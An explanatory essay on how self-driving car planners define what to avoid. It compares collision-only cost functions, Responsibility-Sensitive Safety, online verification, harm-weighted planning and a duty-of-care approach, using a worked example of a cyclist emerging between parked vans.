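# Should Autonomous Systems Model Harm to Human Life, or Only Aim to Avoid Collisions?

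## What an autonomous system is told to avoid

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a road vehicle without a human driver. Such systems already operate in some cities, and Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many times a second, the system chooses where the vehicle goes next, which requires some measure of how bad it is to do things such as drift out of the lane, brake hard, arrive late or hit something. Drones and warehouse robots need such a measure too, though most of the literature is about cars.

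An engineer can define "hitting something" in that measure as physical contact alone, or can also account for how badly a collision would hurt people, how many it would hurt, and whether they are on foot or in a vehicle. Some of those who build or study these systems think that avoiding collisions is enough. Others hold that the car owes care to each person around it but must not weigh one person's injury against another's. A third group wants it to minimise expected injury or share the risk fairly. Some reply to all of them that every control design trades some lives against others, whatever its designers believe they specified.

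### From sensors to a path

In the classical design, perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type such as car, cyclist or traffic cone. Prediction software then estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds, often as a range of possible paths. The planner generates candidate paths for the vehicle, scores them and picks the best. A controller turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with new readings.

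*Closing the Loop* (2025) gives the planner's task in its standard form:

$$\min \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} J_k(z_k, u_k) + J_N(z_N)$$

Here $z_k$ is the state of the vehicle at time step $k$ (its position and speed), $u_k$ is the control input, and $J$ is the cost function, which scores each candidate path, with lower scores being better. The system looks for the lowest-scoring path that the vehicle can physically follow and that stays within the limits the designers set on where it may go.

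What goes into $J$? Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, build a small one from scratch. They take the error $e$ between the car's path and the desired path at $N$ moments, square it and add up the results. A controller that minimises this alone will follow the line closely and saw at the steering wheel to do it. So they add a second term for changes in the steering angle $\delta$, and give each term a weight:

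$$J = C_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2 \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} |\delta(j+1) - \delta(j)|$$

A larger $C_2$ makes the car steer more gently but follow the line less closely. A person has to choose the ratio, because the mathematics does not determine which one is right. Fuller cost functions work the same way with more terms. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) adds up path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and a penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit, but has no term for injury.

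This is less clear-cut in newer systems trained end to end, where a neural network learns to turn sensor data into a path and engineers no longer write out every preference by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all moving toward this approach. It quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying the company dropped its older modular code because "codifying human values was really difficult."

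Learned systems still contain values, though. A network trained to predict what recorded drivers did will pick up their priorities along with their skills. In reinforcement learning, where the software practises in simulation and collects rewards and penalties, the reward function is a cost function with its sign reversed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this kind of training, plus a separate validation layer on the car that checks each path the network generates. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gives a reason to distrust a single network when he says that even the best models "still hallucinate". Somebody at Waymo therefore has to decide which behaviour to penalise in training and which paths the validation layer should block, much as somebody once had to choose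 $C_1$ and $C_2$.

### Weights and constraints

However large a finite penalty a planner assigns to a collision, a large enough penalty for something else can always outweigh it. Suppose the planner assigns 100 penalty points to a collision and 1 to each second of delay. It will choose a guaranteed collision over a two-minute delay, because the delay adds up to 120 points.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used published reward functions to compare a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with one where the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine functions they could evaluate, seven scored the crash higher. The other two scored it lower, but even the most cautious function scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. These functions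 came from research projects (one was a racing game), not the software of any taxi fleet, but they show how easily a reasonable-looking weight can turn out to be absurd.

A hard constraint can't be traded off against other goals, because the planner discards every path that violates it and compares penalties only among the rest. Gerdes and Thornton prefer this approach for collisions, so that the car avoids the collision however abruptly it has to steer. The alternative, penalising a struck pedestrian a million times as heavily as a jerk of the wheel, also makes the optimisation numerically unstable.

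When no path satisfies every constraint, the planning problem has no solution, but a car moving at 50 km/h still needs a path to follow. Engineers usually handle this with a soft constraint, which holds as long as some path satisfies it. When none does, the solver instead applies a very large penalty for breaking it. This works, but the constraint becomes a weight again in exactly those emergencies where the car is going to hit something.

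The alternative is to rank the rules strictly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path violates it, and the rules are ranked by priority. In the simplest case, the planner compares paths on the top rule and moves to the next only to break a tie. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort and progress, no gain in either can justify a collision. The drawback is rigidity, since a tiny difference on the top rule outweighs an enormous one on a lower rule.

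Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, get the same ordering from an ordinary solver by rounding each violation and combining the results into a single number, with the top rule in the leading digits. They note that weighting is still the most common way to set priorities, although weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread.

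Many working formulas mix the two. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing driving software, scores each planned path like this:

$$\text{score} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

Every term runs from 0 to 1. $EP$ is progress along the route, $TTC$ drops to zero if the car comes too close in time to a collision, and $C$ is comfort. A gain in one of these three can offset a loss in another. $NC$ (no at-fault collision) and $DAC$ (staying on the drivable surface) multiply everything else, so a zero in either makes the whole score zero. A smooth, safe path that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the car hits a static object, the score halves. If it is at fault in a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, the score is 0 at any speed.

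Some planners use the formula to evaluate paths, in addition to being graded with it. *NAVSIM* took it from a planner that uses it to rank its own candidate paths, and *CLOVER* (2026) uses it to measure path quality for a learned planner. *PlanWAM* (2026) also scores its results with the formula and calls the two multipliers "safety gates".

### Five things the collision term could contain

Whether the collision term is a weight, a constraint or the top rule in a list, someone has to decide what it measures. The possible measures range from coarse to fine.

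The coarsest instruction is to avoid all contact, with every collision counted alike. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many research systems apply a fixed penalty if the car hits something and none if it does not. They object that a low-speed bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The *NAVSIM* score is only slightly finer, since it separates road users from static objects.

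The term could also include severity, meaning how physically violent the collision is. One formula in the same review sets the penalty at $-x(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the car's speed when it hits and $x$ is a number the designer chooses. With speeds in metres per second, a collision at 50 km/h is penalised a little over five times as heavily as one at 21 km/h. Minimising this penalty favours braking even when braking cannot prevent the collision, and it requires only measurements the car already makes. Censi and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the kinetic energy that the collision transfers to human bodies. That leaves out energy absorbed by a wall or an empty car, so the software has to detect where the people are.

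A collision that dents a car door can break a cyclist's leg, because the cyclist has no vehicle body to absorb the impact. Gerdes and Thornton propose three ranked rules: do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist; do not collide with another vehicle, unless the first rule requires it; do not collide with any other object, unless one of the rules above requires it. They offer these rules as a way to avoid estimating injury, and the car does only have to sort objects into types, but the order of the types is itself a judgement about who gets hurt worse. They concede that this order can give the wrong result, because a minor injury to a pedestrian might cost society less than extensive property damage.

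A designer might go on to count the people, so that two pedestrians weigh more than one, and a full minibus more than a car with only a driver. This is difficult in practice because a car can count people on a pavement much more easily than people inside another vehicle. Adding one person's injury to another's and treating the sum as something to minimise is also a moral step that the coarser measures do not need.

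The most detailed harm estimate would use personal characteristics such as age, sex and health. A frail 80-year-old is more likely to die from a given impact than a 20-year-old, so an estimate designed only for accuracy will tend to include these characteristics. Gerdes and Thornton repeat a borderline case from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and hits the one wearing a helmet because that rider is more likely to survive. A helmet is not really a personal characteristic, but choosing this way means hitting careful riders.

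Much of the dispute comes from treating these five as one choice. Someone who hears that a car should "model harm" may imagine a machine comparing a child with a pensioner, when the engineer who proposed it meant a penalty that grows with speed. A designer can accept one refinement without accepting the next. For example, a planner could use severity and vulnerability without considering the number of people at risk, or consider the number without considering their ages. Each refinement needs its own information and justification, and an argument against using personal characteristics is not automatically an argument against weighting collisions by speed.

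There is similar confusion about where the estimate is made. A harm model is a rule or learned function that estimates injury from factors such as speed, mass, collision angle and type of road user. One version runs on the car. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the planner calculates the risk to every road user on every candidate path by multiplying collision probability by harm, so the harm estimate has to be quick enough to run while driving. The algorithm also leaves out certain factors by design.

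In the other version, the engineers model harm and the car does not. They can use the model to judge which simulated crashes matter most, then set speeds, following distances and braking thresholds accordingly. The car carries only those settings. Waymo measures its record partly by injuries, and reports more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. The onboard check it describes covers physical limits, traffic laws and the risk of collision. A company can therefore use harm to measure its safety record without building a car that calculates harm.

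### The trolley problem, and a less tidy case

Discussions of this subject usually turn to the trolley problem. Philippa Foot began the philosophical literature in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the problem its name. In the usual version, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most philosophers accept the diversion and most laypeople reject the push, though each gives up one life for five. The problem entered the debate about cars in the 2010s. The philosopher Patrick Lin published *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars* in Wired in July 2013. By June 2015 the question was making headlines, such as Techdirt's *Should Your Self-Driving Car Be Programmed To Kill You* (2015), and the textbook section *Social Impact*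 quotes Barack Obama in 2016 on a car that can spare a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its own occupant. The Moral Machine survey later presented such cases to millions of people. According to Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, accident scenarios of this kind came to dominate the discussion. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks this was a mistake. The bystander makes one choice and knows what will follow, while a car makes a long series of choices from incomplete information, so Roff argues that we should examine the objective its engineers gave it. That seems right about how the machine works, but a planner that finds no clear path still has to rank the bad ones.

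A case with probabilities is more useful. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* asks what a car should do when a bicycle suddenly enters its lane and the alternative is oncoming traffic. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) recommends building a protected cycle lane, which is good advice for a city but doesn't help the car's planner decide what to do. The version below adds a row of parked vans and uses illustrative figures that don't come from crash records.

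A car with one occupant travels at 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s. A cyclist comes out between parked vans and stops in the lane 14 m ahead. The system takes 0.3 s to react, and in that time the car covers 4.17 m, which leaves 9.83 m for braking. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², its speed on reaching the cyclist is

$$v = \sqrt{13.89^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 9.83} \approx 5.96 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 21 km/h. To stop completely it would have needed a little over 16 m. The planner has three candidate paths. In the table, $p$ is the probability of each collision and $H$ is the harm to a person if it happens, from 0 (none) to 1 (worst).

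| Option | Possible collision | p | Who bears the harm | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | Cyclist | 0.9 | Cyclist | 0.10 |
| B. Steer left into the oncoming lane | Cyclist | 0.05 | Cyclist | 0.20 |
| | Oncoming car | 0.3 | One person in each car | 0.15 each |
| C. Steer right into an empty parked van | Van | 1.0 | The car's occupant | 0.02 |
| | Cyclist | 0.02 | Cyclist | 0.20 |

The probability of a collision in option A is below 1 because the cyclist might still get clear. The harm to the cyclist is higher in B and C because tyres have limited grip. A car that uses some of it to turn has less for braking, so it would hit the cyclist at a higher speed if the swerve failed. The oncoming driver in B may brake or move over, so that collision is far from certain. The collision with the van in C is certain, but the van is empty, and the car's occupant is protected by a seat belt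 and a crumple zone.

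## The case for avoiding collisions and nothing more

Many engineers would object to having to choose a row from this table, because the car was doing 50 km/h past vans that could have hidden someone. With the same brakes and reaction time, a car at just under 46 km/h would have stopped short of the cyclist, and its planner would have had nothing to compare. These engineers would argue that if designers get speed, spacing and sensing right, a clear path nearly always exists, so the software only has to find it and needs no model of injury.

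### What the companies say

David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, gave the purest version of this view. The French car site Caradisiac, in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die, 2026), reports him as saying that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers do not. He says engineers design the car never to enter such a situation and never to react too late. According to the site, Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which develops self-driving vehicles for the Volvo Group, also rejects the scenario. The site doesn't seem entirely convinced, and follows its summary of the claim with "Vraiment ?" (Really?).

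Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, held a similar view but allowed a little more for bad luck. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes him as saying the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. He reasoned that the car's information is most reliable for what lies directly ahead, and that it can control hard braking more precisely than a swerve. He said only "a pretty extreme situation" would change that answer.

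According to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said the cars did not know who was on the pavement and could not judge one person's worth against another's, "convict versus nun". But he also said the system worked hardest to avoid vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then things that don't move.

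That is the same order as Gerdes and Thornton's three rules, and it already treats some kinds of contact as worse than others. A Google patent put numbers on a similar idea. According to the cycling site road.cc, its worked example gives a "risk magnitude" of 5,000 to being hit by a truck, 20,000 to a head-on crash with another car and 100,000 to hitting a pedestrian. Google chose these figures to show how the algorithm works, so they may never have been used in a car. An article in The Conversation says self-driving cars are basically designed to avoid accidents where possible and to minimise speed at impact where not, which also takes severity into account.

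So the companies' position is less absolute than Twohig's wording suggests. They reject judging who people are, but some of them rank what the car might hit, and the software may also factor in the speed of impact. Waymo also doesn't promise that its cars will never kill anyone. Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* (2025) reports Tekedra Mawakana's view that the public will accept a fatal crash in exchange for safer roads overall.

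### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

For a version of the position that an engineer could check line by line, the best source is Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that belongs to Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by giving up on the idea that a car can avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it, and the only way to rule that out is to stay in the car park. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns one reading of the legal duty of care into mathematics. It starts from five rules:

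1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

None of them mentions injury. The first becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes. It will stop in time if the gap is at least

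$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and afterwards it brakes at no less than $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The front car brakes at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The small plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

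Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be about 40 m, or two seconds of driving. If the designers instead assume that the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², its braking distance drops to 36.75 m and the required gap to 22 m, a reduction of nearly half with no change in the road or the traffic.

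The assumption about the front car matters just as much. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 40 m gap is 5 m too short, and the rear car could hit it at up to 23 km/h. Setting $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ to infinity would prevent this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would increase the gap in this example to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think normal traffic could not flow that way, and they want regulators to set the values.

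*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, says the model permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving. The boundary between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Critics would add that setting any such boundary means putting a value on lives.

#### The proper response

Under RSS, a gap shorter than the minimum is dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. It must then brake by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

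The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, it was safe the moment before, so the rear car has just enough room to respond and either restore a safe gap or stop fully without hitting the car in front. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes unsafe.

RSS has matching definitions for sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the lane and across it, so RSS requires a car to correct whichever distance became unsafe last. A car that was drifting towards its neighbour has to stop drifting, and one that was closing on the car ahead has to brake.

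When several road users are nearby, the car works out its response to each of them separately, without comparing one with another, and obeys the strictest limit. Treating them separately keeps the calculation small, and the proof depends on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that under a more generous rule, which has a car speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate for one and brake for the other.

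Rule 5 applies when somebody else fails to respond properly. The car must then brake or steer out of the way if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing in a residential street who takes half a second to react, and who speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s², could move 50 cm before stopping. The car has to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. At a crossing where pedestrians have a red light, the car may assume that a waiting person will stay on the pavement. It must brake if the person steps out while there is still room. If they step out later and the car hits them, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

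The model also lets the planner assume that someone hidden behind a parked car will not cut into the road, but the cyclist between the vans did. Under RSS, the car could therefore bear no responsibility, depending on the values regulators chose for hidden road users, even though the cyclist would still be in its path. The RSS paper proves that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules, and calls this result "utopia". The name seems fair, because even small children and drunk drivers would have to follow the rules.

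### Keeping a way out in reserve

Another method gives a similar guarantee by recalculating what could happen as the car drives. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer that checks each path the planner proposes. The layer calculates the reachable set of every other road user, meaning everywhere that person or vehicle could go in the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules. The car may follow a proposed path only if it also has a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all of these sets and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill.

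*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) also uses an inductive argument. The car begins in a safe state with a verified fallback. At each step it looks for a path that will leave it with a fallback at the next step too, and if it finds none, it carries out the fallback it verified at the previous step. The designers still have to decide how hard the car should brake in that fallback. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but it takes longer. Other people could reach more of the road in that time, so the car drives too cautiously. The 2018 system brakes at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

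Pek and colleagues tested the safety layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. It let only safe paths through, even when they paired it with a planner that had no information about other road users. In the university article *Security software for autonomous vehicles* (TUM), Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, says the layer caused no loss of driving performance in simulation.

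The check doesn't depend on how a path was chosen, so it also suits software that nobody can inspect line by line. *SanDRA* (2025) has a language model suggest driving actions, and the checker works through the suggestions until one passes. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply a fallback along with its plan.

Pek and colleagues call the property they guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car will not cause an accident as long as other road users do what traffic rules allow. Someone who breaks those rules may be outside the reachable set the software calculated.

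### Reasons to leave injury out

The strongest reason is that engineers can prove claims about distances, which matters because showing that a car is safe through road testing alone is impractical. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and argue that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road at 30 mph would take about 30 billion miles, and changing one line of the planning code would mean starting over. Waymo's 200 million miles are less than 1% of the miles needed.

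A proof avoids the mileage problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the RSS following rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. It proves that a car obeying the rule has no collisions along the lane, then translates the model into working code while preserving the proof.

A harm model offers no comparable proof. An engineer could prove that a planner always chooses the path with the lowest harm score, but not that 0.10 is the right score for a cyclist hit at 21 km/h. But the RSS proof doesn't cover a cyclist whom the sensors miss, or a driver ahead who brakes harder than RSS assumes.

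The collision-only approach also needs very little information about people. RSS uses positions, speeds, rough types and who has priority. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory and Vehicle Dynamics*, finds that a car comparing harms could not get most of the information it would need. Its sensors see a crowd from the side, so two people on the pavement may hide a third. Clothes hide much of a person's build, and age is very hard to estimate reliably by sight. One published dilemma depends on whether some pedestrians are drunk, which no camera can establish. An emergency lasts seconds, so a car could look such things up only if the whole fleet collected everyone's data all the time.

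A system that doesn't rank victims is also unlikely to target particular people. In remarks that Stanford CIS republished, Patrick Lin extends the case of the helmeted motorcyclist to cars with good safety records, such as Volvos. If crash software aimed for those cars, buyers would have a reason to avoid them. This is a serious concern for software that estimates how well each potential victim would survive, but it barely applies to a penalty based only on speed at impact.

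### What happens if the planner counts collisions

"Avoid collisions" gives a planner clear instructions as long as some path avoids them. In the running example no path certainly does, so somebody has to turn the phrase into a score. The obvious choice is the expected number of collisions, which is the sum of the probabilities in each option:

| Option | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.9 |
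| B. Steer into the oncoming lane | 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35 |
| C. Steer into the empty van | 1.0 + 0.02 = 1.02 |

The planner picks B, which crosses into oncoming traffic with a 30% chance of a head-on crash. The alternative is certain to hit a parked van, and the planner counts both collisions equally. The software is working as designed, since B is the path with the fewest expected collisions.

Few people who hold the collision-only view would want this, and Chatham's rule doesn't lead to it. A car that brakes in its lane takes option A, although A has more than twice as many expected collisions as B. Under RSS, the car would also brake. The fifth RSS rule requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it causes no other accident, and a manoeuvre with a 30% chance of a head-on crash is hard to reconcile with that condition. Read literally, the rule also excludes scraping the empty van, because that is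 another accident and RSS has no way to treat it as a less serious one.

So the position has two versions, which require different actions in an emergency. A car that minimises the number of collisions enters the oncoming lane, while a car that follows a fixed rule stays behind the cyclist. The fixed rule therefore needs a justification other than the number of collisions.

Davnall answers first that tyre grip is limited, so in options B and C the car hits at a higher speed if the swerve fails. Swerving can also exceed the tyres' grip and make the car skid. The car may then spin and hit something side-on, where its crumple zone doesn't help. A car that brakes in a straight line is also easier for other people to predict and avoid. Davnall concludes that straight-line braking is always the least risky choice.

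This is a good argument for braking, but it depends on facts about injury. Davnall prefers the lower speed because slower impacts kill fewer people, and cites crash statistics to show it. The car doesn't have to calculate any of this, because the designers did so when they chose the rule. Davnall's main claim also excludes cases where one of the car's alternatives is to hit another vehicle on the road, so it doesn't apply to option B.

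The weights in Google's patent give a third result. If the cyclist counts as a pedestrian, A scores 90,000 and B scores 11,000. If hitting the van is as bad as being hit by the truck, C has the lowest score, 7,000, and the car steers into the van. But if the van's weight is raised from 5,000 to 10,000, B is the best option again. Ranking types of collision helps, but the choice between scraping a van and risking a head-on crash then depends on a number picked for an illustration.

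### Whether rare and unreal cases matter

A defender can reply that an invented example with invented probabilities is a poor reason to redesign a car. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* calls real trolley problems for drivers "vanishingly unlikely". The driver would have to notice the coming collision early enough to consider alternatives, have only one alternative, also fatal, and still have time to steer into it. The article adds that such crashes never appear in the news or in court decisions. Automation should make them even rarer, because reactions quick enough to let a car choose a victim would usually let it stop or slow down instead.

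*Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* likewise finds no evidence that human drivers face forced choices between two fatal outcomes. Sam Anthony, who co-founded a company that makes software for self-driving cars, wrote it with Julian De Freitas, then a doctoral candidate in psychology. They accept that engineers may teach cars to put more effort into avoiding pedestrians than parked cars, the same ranking Urmson gives.

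The rarity claim is plausible, though some of the evidence for it is thin. Techdirt reports that, according to Chatham, Google's cars had met nothing close to the dilemma in millions of automated miles. But the RSS figures put human drivers at one fatal accident in roughly 30 million miles, so a fleet could easily cover a few million without any fatal crash, let alone one with a choice of victims. The World Economic Forum article shows that a choice between two deaths is rare, but the running example is much milder, requiring only that a car cannot stop in time and has more than one place to go.

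In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) argues that rarity doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant, because a case can be informative even if it never occurs. Keeling does regard some as realistic, such as one in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge and the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. But Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, yet the law describes how real gases behave in a wide range of conditions. Similarly, in Keeling's view, trolley cases hold everything else fixed so that we can see whether one feature of an action makes a moral difference.

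Keeling's own example fits the collision-only view better than one might expect. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill people. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, only the motorcyclist dies. Keeling thinks the car may brake, because it matters whether the car does harm or merely allows it. A car built to avoid collisions would also brake, while one built purely to minimise deaths would accelerate.

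The same method also works against collision counting. Imagine a car that is certain to hit either a plastic bin or a child. Each path contains one collision, so the count gives the planner no reason to choose the bin. Even if this never happens on a road, the case shows that what the car hits matters when the number of collisions is equal. That is just as true when the collision probabilities are 0.9 and 0.35.

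Some philosophers have used trolley cases as inputs to algorithms that would run in the car and determine what it does in each kind of crash. One such algorithm compares everyone's chance of survival under each option and picks the option where the lowest chance is highest. Keeling concedes to the engineers that there is a decisive objection to using the cases this way. The car has no obvious way to be certain how many people are involved, let alone how likely each is to survive, and explicit rules of this kind fit badly with learned driving software. Keeling would rather have the people who design the car use the cases to inform their work.

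## The case for a duty of care to each person, without comparing harms

RSS gives little guidance for a crash the car can no longer avoid, but a car running it would still do something as it closed on the cyclist. In the Stanford HAI interview, Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and co-author of the three ranked rules described earlier, accepts that companies don't program their cars for trolley problems. But he thinks it is fair to ask what the cars would do in one, because they will behave in some way whether someone designed that behaviour or it emerged from the rules.

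Ford has a policy of always following the law. Gerdes and a group of collaborators at Ford asked whether that policy covers automated driving and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic rule. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) presents their answer. The car obeys the traffic code unless it has to break it to avoid a collision. When someone creates a conflict, the car does everything it can for that person without drawing anyone else into the conflict, and without comparing how badly each person would be hurt.

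### What the rule requires

The first principle is that the car owes a strict duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. Under the second, the car may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, the car has no lawful way to avoid it, obeying the rule would lead to greater harm, and the manoeuvre would not breach the duty owed to anyone else. "Harm" means a collision of any severity, so the car compares a collision with no collision, never one injury with another. In all other situations, it obeys explicit traffic rules, even where human drivers routinely don't. If the law leaves room for judgement, as with driving around a double-parked van, the car may keep traffic moving as long as the risk is reasonable.

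D'Amato and colleagues argue that American law already works this way. A driver who breaks a traffic rule in an emergency can plead necessity. In Florida, the driver must show that the danger was real and imminent, that no reasonable alternative existed, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. A Texas court held that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. California's jury instructions go further, since ordinary care includes swerving as well as braking when it is a reasonable way to avoid the collision. A car that only braked in a straight line could therefore fail to meet this standard.

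To turn this into software, the planner draws boundaries around the car. The collision envelope is the car's own outline plus a margin for sensor error. The larger duty-of-care envelope is the smallest distance to another road user or object that still counts as reasonable care, given the speed, the road surface and who or what is nearby. Whoever breaches it, or is about to, is the "imminent hazard". If the planner predicts that the hazard will also enter the collision envelope, it looks for a path in this order:

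1. Avoid the collision, obey the traffic code and stay outside the duty-of-care distance from everyone.
2. Do the same, but allow the hazard inside that distance.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the traffic code, without bringing anyone new inside the distance, and finish either back within the code or in a safe state.
4. If no path avoids the collision, brake and steer as hard as necessary to make it less severe, still without bringing in anyone new.

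Collision avoidance alone has no equivalent of the fourth step. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the car can't stop in time. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If someone is coming the other way, the car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

These boundaries resemble the RSS distances but are usually smaller. D'Amato and colleagues say the RSS following distance is considerably greater than the law requires, because Mobileye designed it to guarantee that no collision occurs. A distance that large could rule out a helpful swerve. The distance can also depend on whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle, so vulnerability can affect it even though the planner never scores an injury.

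### Why the car should not compare harms

The main argument is that driving is a social contract. People accept the risks of the road on the understanding that others will take reasonable care, which the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions have defined over a century. Someone who follows the rules can expect to travel safely. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerdes asks why it would be acceptable to avoid a bicycle by steering into a car that was obeying the law. D'Amato and colleagues put the argument in terms of rights. They cite Judith Jarvis Thomson, who borrowed Ronald Dworkin's phrase "Rights trump utility" to argue that a greater total benefit doesn't justify violating one person's rights.

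In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) uses the same contract to answer how safe is safe enough. On this view, society has already decided this by requiring drivers to act reasonably, keep a lookout and control their vehicles.

It is less clear that a standard written for people should apply unchanged to autonomous cars. Davnall notes that courts are lenient towards a driver who has to make a snap judgement. Engineers decide months or years before any emergency what the car will do, so that reason for leniency doesn't apply to them. Part of the reason the law doesn't require human drivers to compare outcomes may be that they can't do it in half a second.

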